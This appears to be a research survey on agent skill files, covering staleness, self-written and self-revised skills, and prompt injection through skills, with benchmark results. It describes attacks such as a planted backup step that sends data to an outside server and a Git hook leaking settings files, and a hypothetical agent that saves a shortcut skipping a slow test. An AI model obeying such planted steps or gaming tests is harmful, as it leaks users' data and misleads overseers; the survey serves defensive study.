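The team has to keep that settings file correct for its application to work, so the agent would have found `db-3` there. The original step stored a second copy of a fact that was likely to change, in a place where nobody would think to update it. The new line still works only if the agent reads the settings file.

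### How skills and context files go out of date

Developers revise agent instructions, at least in context files. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. Developers had changed 67.0% of the Claude Code files in more than one commit (a recorded set of changes), and about 60% of the Codex and GitHub Copilot files. The typical gap between changes was about a day for Claude Code and Codex, and three days for Copilot.

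Most of this work is adding text. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three products. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 changes and found that 66 added instructions and 32 revised existing ones, but they recorded only 19 deletions. They did not check whether the instructions were still true, but a file that gains rules much faster than it loses them seems likely to collect some that no longer apply or that conflict with newer ones.

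Huang and colleagues found that 58.5% of the skills in their sample had changed fewer than five times since their creation, even though the sample excluded skills with very little history. Of successive changes to a skill, 83.1% came within a week of the previous one. Huang and colleagues suggest that skill authors adjust a skill during early use and then leave it alone. That is plausible, but the data end in April 2026, about six months after the format's release, so many of the skills were too new to show long gaps. In a subset of 5,628 frequently edited skills, 18.6% of changes concerned the steps to carry out, 7.1% recovery from failure and 4.7% verification.

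Copied skills can also become outdated. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched 3,709 skills in software projects to originals in the skills.sh registry. About 70% were nearly identical to the original, and developers never modified 53% after adopting them. The copies also rarely took in later updates from the registry, so if the original author corrects a dangerous command, most projects that copied the skill will keep the old one. Gao and colleagues point out that a person reading an outdated guide can notice the mismatch and work around it, whereas an agent acts on the text.

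An agent could update the skills itself whenever the software changes, but a direct test of this gave mixed results. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, took 105 software releases from 57 repositories and prepared a set of skills for the version before each release. The median set contained 92 lines that the release had made obsolete. Six agents received the skills along with the complete record of code changes, and had to revise the obsolete lines without disturbing the rest. The score combines the two requirements:

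F1 = 2 × (obsolete lines changed) / (all obsolete lines + all original lines changed)

If a set has 100 obsolete lines and the agent changes 80 lines, 60 of them obsolete, the agent scores 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 67%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the obsolete lines, but 44% of its edits were to lines that the release had not clearly invalidated. MiniMax mostly edited the right lines but changed only 22.6% of the obsolete ones. On 20 of the hardest releases, telling the agents which skill files needed work raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

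Duan and colleagues chose releases that were likely to affect skills, so their results don't show how often releases in general do. They also didn't test whether the remaining obsolete lines caused agents to fail at real tasks, and stronger models are now available. But the agents were given the full list of changes and asked to update the skills. Most agents don't get that help in practice, and in the staging example nobody would have known to ask for an update.

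### What linters can and cannot detect

A linter is a program that checks text against fixed rules without running it. The standard's validator, skills-ref, checks only the header. Another linter, agnix, has 385 rules for six agent platforms. Linters can reliably find a missing description, a home-directory path, or a reference in SKILL.md to a file that isn't in the folder.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that a linter with only three rules, covering the description, the repeated heading, and excess code or examples, would find 71.9% of the faults in their collection. It would also flag 85.9% of all files, often for the harmless heading, so skill authors would probably soon ignore it. Two further rules, for exposed secrets and unguarded destructive commands, would be more useful. In the full simulation, adding them raised coverage of description and safety faults from 74.7% to 98.6%. These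 percentages cover only faults that the study's 31 checks can detect.

The staging address would pass all 31. A rule against server names could flag it but would also flag every correct address, because the text of a skill can't show which server customers are using today. A linter also can't tell whether steps are in a safe order, or whether two sensible rules will conflict during a particular task. Even for secrets, the surrounding text matters. Skill authors filed 108 appeals against security warnings on ClawHub, a public skill registry, and 63 concerned password-related patterns in legitimate security skills.

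Automatic repair has similar limits. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, 200 faulty skills and a list of the faults in each. It removed 58.4% of the faults, meaning only that the check no longer found them, and rarely introduced new ones. It fixed none of the commands that bypassed safety checks, though the sample contained few of these. A stronger model would probably do better.

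### Unsafe actions with harmless skills

A skill can increase risk even when everything in it is correct, because an agent that learns to use a tool can also misuse it. The best evidence comes from ClawsBench, which simulates Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Its skills are ordinary reference guides to each service's commands.

Of the 44 tasks, 24 tempt the agent into doing harm, for instance by asking it to share a folder that contains confidential files. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs on these tasks that received a negative score for a harmful action. Li, Choe and colleagues varied the skills separately from a prompt with ten general rules, five of them about safety. These were the unsafe action rates for the five agents tested in all four conditions:

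| Model and harness | Neither | Skills only | Rules only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0% | 48% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 18% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1% | 21% | 15% | 13% |

Skills raised the rate by 9 to 48 points for every agent that started with nothing. But before they had skills, those agents were safe mainly because they could do very little. They completed at most 10% of the ordinary tasks, and many runs on OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, ended within three steps.

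Comparing agents that could already use the services is more informative. The rules alone raised task completion about as much as the skills did, and adding skills to the rules increased the rate of unsafe actions only for Flash-Lite, the weakest model. For the other three agents, the rate fell by two to four percentage points, which could easily be chance. Flash-Lite's 48% rate in Gemini CLI also depended on the harness. Li, Choe and colleagues attribute it to a safety checker that allows every action if it fails to start.

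These percentages don't carry over to software engineering. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke violations, and none of them involved a code repository. Coding agents also know common tools such as Git and SQL from training, so a skill about those tools adds less ability. GPT-5.4 in Codex may be a closer comparison, since it could already complete 30% of the ordinary office tasks without skills or rules. With both, it completed 59%, and its unsafe action rate was 10% with or without them.

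A skill for a company's private deployment tool is more like the office skills. It gives an agent the command that releases software to customers, which the agent may not otherwise know. The agent can then release the right version when asked, but it can also release the wrong one.

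## Skills that agents write and revise themselves

An agent can write skills as well as follow them. After a task, a model reads the record of the work, extracts a procedure that might be useful again, and saves it as a SKILL.md file. An agent in a later session can find the file in its catalogue and load it like any other skill, but it receives nothing else from the earlier session.

When an agent turns an experience into an instruction, it leaves out most of the context. Suppose an agent added the backup step to the migration skill after a failed migration damaged the staging database. The next agent would see step 1 but not why it was added. That does no harm if the lesson is sound. But the format doesn't require an author to record where an instruction came from or how anyone tested it, so the next agent can't tell from the skill alone whether the lesson is sound.

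### Skills written before any attempt

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could replace SkillsBench's curated skills with their own. They ran two sessions for each task. In the first, a creator agent received the task, its files and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions to write something reusable and not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh solver agent attempted the task with the new skills installed. It saw none of the creator's reasoning. These were the pass rates:

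| Model and harness | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 points) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

All three agents did worse with self-generated skills than with none. Missing scores can't explain much of the drop. Opus and GPT-5.5 each lack scores for three of their 261 runs, and Gemini lacks scores for eight. If these runs count as failures, they account for at most 1.1 points of the drop for Opus and GPT-5.5 each, and 3.1 points for Gemini.

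In an early version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points across five combinations of model and harness. The agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task, apparently in one continuous session, so it kept whatever it had learned while writing. The current version passes on only the skill files. This difference is probably the main reason for the larger loss, but the models and some of the tasks also changed, and Li and colleagues did not rerun the old design on the new models.

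They also read a small number of runs with extreme results to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the new skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why pass rates fell by more than 11 points, since an unopened skill should have little effect on an agent's results. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a workspace and a single run, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the solver produced anything.

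Solvers that did use the skills could inherit their mistakes. One task involved calculating the mass of a scanned object. The creator wrote that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. Two solvers ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against exactly this assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checks to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the case is better evidence of misplaced trust than of a clear-cut error.)

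The clearest success for a self-generated skill is not encouraging either, because the skill worked as an answer key for one task. The task was to fix an unstable web page, and the skill's creator had listed the exact components at fault and every identifier that the checks would look for.

### Revising a skill after a failure

In SkillsBench, the creator never saw an agent try the skill. Newer methods run the skill first and revise it when the run fails. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, describe one called SkillPlumber, which works as follows:

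1. A model writes a first skill without attempting the task, and a fresh agent then tries the task with it. If the attempt passes the task's checks, the skill stays as it is.
2. If the attempt fails, a judge model goes through the record of the run and labels each instruction "follow", "not-follow" or "not covered". The last label means that the situation never arose. The judge doesn't know whether the run passed.
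3. Another model investigates the failure. For an instruction the agent did not follow, it considers whether following it would have helped and why the agent passed over it. For one the agent did follow, it considers whether the instruction is wrong. It also looks for guidance that the skill lacks.
4. This model edits the skill and records what it expects the edit to change, or it stops if no edit seems worthwhile.
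5. A fresh agent tries the task with the revised skill. The process ends at the first pass or after five revisions.

Tan and colleagues call these labels instruction-level coverage. The labels help distinguish a bad instruction from a good one that the agent ignored. If a run of the migration skill failed because the agent never ran the tests, step 3 would be labeled "not-follow", and rewriting step 2 wouldn't help. The pointer to the rollback notes would be labeled "not covered" because no migration failed halfway, but that isn't a reason to delete the pointer.

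Tan and colleagues tested the method on 207 tasks from SkillsBench, a hard subset of SWE-Skills-Bench and a third benchmark, SkillLearnBench. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| Model and harness | No skill | First skill | SkillPlumber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenHands | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The last column overstates the method's benefit because it allows up to six attempts per task, while the other two columns allow one. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with its first skill. With five more tries using the same unrevised skill, it solved 48 at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber. More than half of the 24-task gain therefore came from trying again. The share was similar for the other two models.

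For a fairer comparison, Tan and colleagues took the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first skill and ran the final skills on them three more times. The unrevised skills passed an average of 7.0 tasks, and SkillPlumber's passed 22.0. SkillRevise, an earlier method that revises skills without coverage labels, had recovered 17 of the 52 tasks during revision, but its skills passed an average of only 7.3 on replay, barely more than the unrevised ones. A single pass is evidently weak evidence that a revision works, yet SkillPlumber requires only one before it stops revising.

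The labels seem to help, though the evidence for this is weaker. Without them, the method recovered 19 tasks instead of 24. The replay showed the same five-task difference, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 9.7. The larger limitation is that each skill was revised and tested on the same task, so these results don't show whether a revision helps with other tasks of the same kind.

### Rerunning old tasks before accepting a change

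*Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes GSE, a system built for two software-engineering jobs. GSE maintains a whole collection of skills and applies a stricter test, checking each change against past work.

After a failure, GSE removes long command outputs from the record. A model then decides whether the agent searched the wrong places, reasoned badly about the code or carried out a good plan badly. The model proposes an edit to the skills, with a reason and an expected effect. GSE also keeps a graph of which skills depend on each other, work well together or conflict. For example, if one skill starts shortening file output to save tokens, another that needs complete files could stop working, so GSE proposes a matching edit to the second skill.

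GSE then reruns the task that failed and discards the edit if the task still fails. It merges the remaining edits that address the same weakness into a more general version, and reruns past tasks that used the affected skills. It accepts the merged version only if the results don't get worse. No past task has used a completely new skill, so GSE reruns only the failures that prompted it. GSE could therefore accept a new skill that interferes with tasks the agent used to find easy.

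Yang and colleagues evaluated GSE on projects that it had not learned from, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two harnesses. One job was to write tests that expose known bugs in 108 Java methods. The other was to separate 132 real bugs from 368 false alarms in the output of ByteDance's code-review tool. They scored both with F1, which here combines precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) and recall (the share of real bugs found):

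| Job and harness | No skills | Human-written skills | GSE's skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposing bugs, OpenHands | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Exposing bugs, mini-SWE-agent | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Filtering false alarms, OpenHands | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Filtering false alarms, mini-SWE-agent | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

GSE's skills did better than those written by six senior engineers, but the engineers' skills contained mostly general advice, while GSE had learned from failures at the same kind of job. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of that experience than of whether people or models write better skills.

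When Yang and colleagues removed the merging and the replay of past tasks at the same time, F1 in OpenHands fell from 0.70 to 0.54 for false alarms and from 0.31 to 0.27 for exposing bugs, so the effect of replay alone is unknown. GSE's skills raised token use by 21% compared with no skills, slightly less than the human-written ones did.

### What accounts for the gap

The most direct explanation is feedback from execution. SkillPlumber's first skills resemble the self-generated skills in SkillsBench, since a model wrote them before any agent had tried them. These first skills changed the number of tasks solved by between −2 and +5 out of 207. The same models solved far more tasks after seeing those skills fail and revising them, and the replay shows that much of the improvement was real.

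The feedback also has to be reliable. SkillPlumber uses the benchmark's own checks to determine whether a run passed, and GSE learns from known bugs and developers' labels. Most programming requests don't come with such reliable feedback. When Liu and colleagues had agents judge their own practice attempts before rewriting their skills, Kimi K2.5's pass rate fell by seven points in one setting.

How useful a skill is also depends on the source material available when it is written. The creator in SkillsBench had only the task, its files and the model's own knowledge. An experiment with TRUSS, described below, suggests that a model with good documentation may write a useful skill on the first attempt.

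### How a shortcut becomes a standing instruction

All of these methods judge a skill by whether later runs pass, which creates a safety problem when the checks are incomplete. Suppose an agent is using the migration skill to add an optional column for a second phone number. One test, which restores an old backup and checks that the application can read it, takes 20 minutes and exceeds the harness's time limit. The agent skips it, the other tests pass, and the new column works. The model that reviews the run concludes that skipping the test saved time, and it edits step 3:

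```markdown
3. Run the tests, but skip the slow test. If a test fails, correct the migration and run the tests again.
```

The shortcut does no harm at first, because adding an optional column doesn't stop old backups from loading. A few months later, another agent renames a column. Old backups no longer load, but the agent follows the skill and skips the only test that would reveal this. Every agent in between has skipped it too, including those with plenty of time.

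Neither method would necessarily catch the edit. SkillPlumber revises a skill only after a failure, so it would leave the shortcut in place as long as runs passed. GSE would rerun past migrations, but the results would look fine if its checks left out the slow test.

Better checks would still leave a good chance of missing the problem. Suppose the slow test catches a real fault in one migration out of 20. If faults occur independently, ten replayed migrations would contain none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the shortcut would appear safe. The next 50 migrations would then have about a 92% chance of including at least one undetected fault (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A human reviewer might remember why the test exists, but the loop doesn't require anyone to review the edit.

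### Experiments on harmful drift

Some evidence suggests that even harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect short lessons from ordinary web and household tasks, store them in a memory and retrieve up to three at each step. They then gave the agents harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests after gaining experience, on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest increase, and from 39% to 53% for Qwen3-235B, one of the two largest increases.

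The content of the memories mattered more than the added length. In a second experiment, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART requests without memories and 51% with them. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. They argue that lessons from successful tasks teach an agent how to proceed but rarely when to refuse.

Some of the effect comes from the agents becoming more competent. On the household benchmark, 18% to 39% of the responses that turned unsafe did so mainly because the memory had corrected formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing the task. In a further experiment, the agents learned from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. Lessons about refusing harmful requests reduced the damage but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

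Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, come closer to the migration example because they followed actual SKILL.md files from one session to the next. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. The first 18 tasks alternated between three malicious and three harmless ones, and the agent's skills were updated after each group of three. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that inherited only the skills. In one example, a user asked for a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically at certain points) that would send local settings files to an outside address, and asked the agent to save it as the team's standard. Later, someone requested the standard hooks for a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installed one that leaked a settings file. Without the saved skill, the agent handled the same request safely.

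The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21, and the harm carried over to the new session in 15. The updates improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but they increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

Mao and colleagues also tested a defence, SafeEvolve, in the OpenClaw harness. A model inspects each new skill and can delete or narrow unsafe passages but cannot add text. SafeEvolve also removes skills from the collection if harmful outcomes keep following their use. The defence cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also deleted some steps that later tasks needed, so a second version first reran harmless tasks to check that a repaired skill still worked. That version reduced the rate of harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept performance on the new session's tasks within 1.3 points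 of the undefended agent's.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary work produces a dangerous skill, because half of the learning tasks were malicious by design. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) studies a case even further from natural drift, in which an attacker adds malicious skills directly. After the attack, the rate of harmful responses from one self-improving agent, AutoSkill, rose from 6.5% to 19.2%.

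The evidence for accidental drift in coding skills is thin. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience alone can make agents less safe, but they did not study coding or skill files. Mao and colleagues studied skill files but introduced the harm deliberately. Neither group tested whether an agent doing honest work saves shortcuts like the skipped test, or how much damage such shortcuts do later. Together, the two results make the problem plausible, and the migration example could happen without an attacker.

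### Revising a skill because it behaved unsafely

*TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027) proposes treating an unsafe action as a reason to revise a skill, even if the task succeeded. The TRUSS system checks nine safety properties. For example, an agent must have valid authority for any action with serious consequences, use only permitted data, and report results accurately.

A model first writes a complete skill, including any scripts. TRUSS checks the files against the properties it can assess from text alone and sends the skill back if it finds a violation. Otherwise, a test agent loads the skill in a disposable sandbox with artificial data. Every tool request goes through a broker, a program that can block it before it takes effect. A blocked request still counts as a violation, because the skill led the agent to attempt it.

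The record of the run links each violation or failed task to the part of the skill that seems responsible. A model revises that part while trying to preserve what already worked, and the new version has to pass every check from the beginning. If TRUSS runs out of revisions before a skill passes, it returns the skill uncertified, with a list of the unresolved problems.

On SkillGenBench, which supplies source material for writing skills, agents completed 17.1% of the 187 tasks without skills, 29.9% with the generator's first drafts and 52.9% with TRUSS's final versions. The improvement with first drafts suggests that good source material can make them useful. The share of runs that passed the safety evaluation rose from 50.8% without skills to 75.4% with the first drafts and 100% with the final versions. However, the evaluation tested for the kind of violation that TRUSS had already used to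 revise the skills, which makes the 100% pass rate less impressive.

The repair results give a better idea of TRUSS's limits because they rely on another benchmark's checks. Zhang and colleagues used TRUSS to repair skills in 155 cases with embedded attacks. The attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 19.4% with GPT-5.5 and from 46.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded before the repair still worked, though none that had failed before succeeded afterwards. With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely in 52.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 23.9%. The results don't include completion rates for the original skills, so it is unclear how much function the skills lost in repair.

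TRUSS could catch an agent that followed the edited migration skill and then claimed that every test had passed, because its claim would contradict the record. But an agent that reported skipping the slow test would probably violate none of the nine properties. Exposing the problem would require a trial in which the agent changes the database and then has to restore an old backup.

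## Malicious instructions inside skills

An attacker can deliberately add a harmful step to a skill, and it may look as reasonable as the instruction to skip a test that the agent saved by mistake. Suppose the attacker changes step 1 of the migration skill so that the backup also goes to a server outside the company. The agent would send that server a copy of the staging database, finish the migration correctly, and truthfully report that it had made a backup.

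### Why defences built for email don't fit skills

Suppose an agent is summarising a user's email, and one message contains a command to forward the user's passwords. The user asked for a summary, so the message is data, and any command inside it is suspicious. Many defences rely on this distinction between data and instructions. Some mark outside text so the model can recognise it as data, and others search the text for instructions that shouldn't be there. The instruction hierarchy trains models to give text from tools the lowest priority.

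An agent opens a skill to follow its instructions. A program that looks for instructions in data would therefore flag every skill, and a model trained to ignore all commands in tool output would ignore a team's legitimate backup step along with an attacker's instructions.

Another defence fixes the plan in advance. The system works out the permitted actions from the user's request before the model reads any outside text, and that text can't add new ones. But the team wrote the migration skill to add backup and staging steps that a user asking for a second phone number doesn't mention, and a plan fixed beforehand would exclude them. Fixing the plan after the agent has loaded the skill would protect the agent from a malicious web page later in the session, but not from a malicious skill.

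Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, first described the problem of malicious instructions inside skills on 24 October 2025, eight days after Anthropic launched skills. They added a backup step to one of Anthropic's skills for editing presentations. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it sent the presentation to an outside server and reported that it had made a backup. When approving earlier commands, they had chosen not to be asked again, and that approval also covered the upload.

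This was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate. It also assumed the user hadn't read every line of the skill and its scripts, which is probably true of most people who install skills from public registries.

### One instruction, with and without permission

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks work. The researchers planted harmful instructions in 23 skills, for jobs such as document editing, machine learning and payments, and paired these instructions with ordinary user requests. They describe 202 such pairs. In 76, the planted instruction is obviously harmful, such as an instruction to destroy the user's files. In the other 126, it is harmful only in some contexts.

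One of the context-dependent instructions is to back up every edited document to a central server. If the company runs that server and has approved it, the agent should comply. If the server belongs to someone else, complying gives away the company's documents. The skill has the same wording in both cases, so a model can't tell from the skill alone which case it is in.

Schmotz and colleagues therefore ran the context-dependent pairs under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no policy about the action. In the second, its standing instructions included a policy that permitted the action, and in the third, a policy that forbade it. A separate model then inspected the agent's output, files and command history to decide whether it had carried out the planted instruction. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it had, although with permission this is the correct behaviour.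 Each model ran in its developer's own harness, with these results:

| Model | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, permitted | Context-dependent, forbidden | Obviously harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
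| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% |

A perfect agent would carry out every permitted action and no forbidden ones, a difference of 100 points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the largest difference of any model, at 29.5 points.

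Forbidding the action lowered the rate for 10 of the 11 models, but Gemini 3 Flash still did what the policy forbade in more than half of its runs. The policy's wording may explain some of these failures. In the backup example, the permitting policy names the server, while the forbidding one only bans transfers to "unapproved destinations" or without proper logging, so the agent has to infer that this server isn't approved.

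Permitting the action raised the rate for seven models and lowered it for four. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in 26.6% of runs with no policy, but in only 1.4% when the policy explicitly allowed the action. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the permission made the model more suspicious. One of the model's written explanations supports this, because it called the policy itself an injection attempt. The permission was real, though the same response would be a good one to a forged permission.

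Haiku 4.5's low rates are less impressive given that it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks with no policy, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3% of the obviously harmful instructions, which can be recognised as harmful without a policy. Attackers succeed more often when they can try several versions of an instruction. In a set of 36 obviously harmful instructions, at least one version succeeded for 83.3% on Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% on Opus 4.5. Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a bundled script than in SKILL.md, in many cases because the agent ran the script without reading it.

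One of the 23 skills was for database migrations, and none of the attacks planted in it worked. In the skills for documents and presentations, the highest success rates were about 45%. The skills contained different attacks, though, so the difference isn't evidence that migration skills are safer.

### Inconsistent counts and the 80% headline

The counts in *SKILL-INJECT* are inconsistent. The benchmark's description lists 30 obvious and 41 context-dependent instructions, 71 in all, but the introduction gives 70 and the table of attack types adds up to 76. The results cover 139 context-dependent pairs and 82 obviously harmful injections, while the description gives 126 and 76 pairs. Of these two sets of counts, only the larger fits the published percentages.

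The headline attack success rate of up to 80% has a similar problem. In the text, the rates with no policy run from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the full table gives 8.6% and 67.6% for the same models. The table is the safer source, because all its rates correspond to whole numbers out of 139 and the text's 79.0% doesn't.

A later paper, *SkillSecurer* (2026), summarises the results as 7–17% for Opus 4.5 and 57–83% for Gemini models. These ranges appear to combine two measurements: the rate for forbidden actions and the rate for obviously harmful ones over repeated tries. Despite this variation, most of these agents were easy to attack through a skill, but a single percentage from this benchmark means little without the model and the condition it came from.

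Besides the policies, Schmotz and colleagues tested screening as a second defence, in which a model reads a skill and recommends or rejects it. Seven models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and only 4% to 35% of those with planted instructions. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected every altered skill even when a policy had authorised the action, so this screening would also block a legitimate backup.

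### Attacks that use the files around a skill

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to the files an agent uses along with a skill, such as scripts, settings, stored notes and reference documents. It has 155 attack cases built from 47 SkillsBench tasks, and the user's request is always harmless. A program written for each case checks the files and records from the run for evidence of the unsafe action, so the main results don't depend on another model's judgment.

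| Harness and model | Attack success | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Kimi Code CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |

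Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate and nearly the highest task success rate, so it didn't resist attacks merely by doing less. The harness mattered a lot for GLM-5.1, which was 17 points more vulnerable in Codex than in Claude Code, but hardly at all for MiniMax-M2.7.

When Zhang and colleagues tested TRUSS's repairs in a separate run on the same 155 cases, the rates before any repair were within about three points of these for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A 17-point difference is therefore unlikely to be luck.

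Agents were most vulnerable to misleading examples, summaries and reference material, which succeeded as attacks in 58.7% of cases on average. Attacks that depended on tampered software tools succeeded in 19.2%, and Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful about changes to things they run. This seems to conflict with *SKILL-INJECT*, where agents often ran scripts without reading them. Perhaps agents are less suspicious of an ordinary script than of a changed toolchain, but neither study tested this.

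On a subset of 60 cases, the attacks lowered the full-task success rate of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 50.0% to 31.7%. Some runs completed the user's task and also carried out the attack, so a correct result doesn't show that the run was safe.

Jin and colleagues also tried two defences on the 60 cases. For Codex, they added trusted instructions about which material to believe, and fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks. For Claude Code, they added checks on its tool calls, which blocked several risky actions without lowering the overall attack success rate.

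These rates show what happens after an attacker has altered the files. They don't estimate the risk in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks that suited their attacks.

### Whether newer models resist better

Developers report large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In browser tests, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 alone and in none of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

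Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. It also describes the new model as more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models automatically by attacking them. The company says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the models it attacks earn one when they resist and still finish their task. As those models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection, where the attack is in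 the prompt itself.

The problem with skills is closer to indirect injection, where the attack arrives in outside content, than to direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, which were 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. This is a secondhand account of a developer's own test, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

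These improvements may not carry over to skills. A model can learn to resist malicious instructions in web pages by distrusting commands in data, but this doesn't help with a skill file, which it is supposed to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists special training against prompt injection among the model's protections. But in *SKILL-INJECT*, the model carried out 47.5% of the actions that a policy had forbidden.

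A University of Washington study (Vaughan, 2026) also found that attacks planted in the memory and instruction files an agent relies on succeeded more often than attacks in outside content. The most capable models refused to carry out the planted instruction but left it in place, where the agent could read it in the next session.

Independent tests in 2026 still found that coding agents often followed malicious instructions in skills. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026), Gemini CLI attempted harmful commands in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72–74%. The Qwen figure is unreliable because the three judge models agreed no more than chance would predict. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without running it.

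*Poisoned Skills* (2026) reports an average success rate of 45% for malicious skill files, with the rate about five times higher on the most vulnerable model than on the least vulnerable. *SkillSecurer* cites another study that found success rates of 34–57% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

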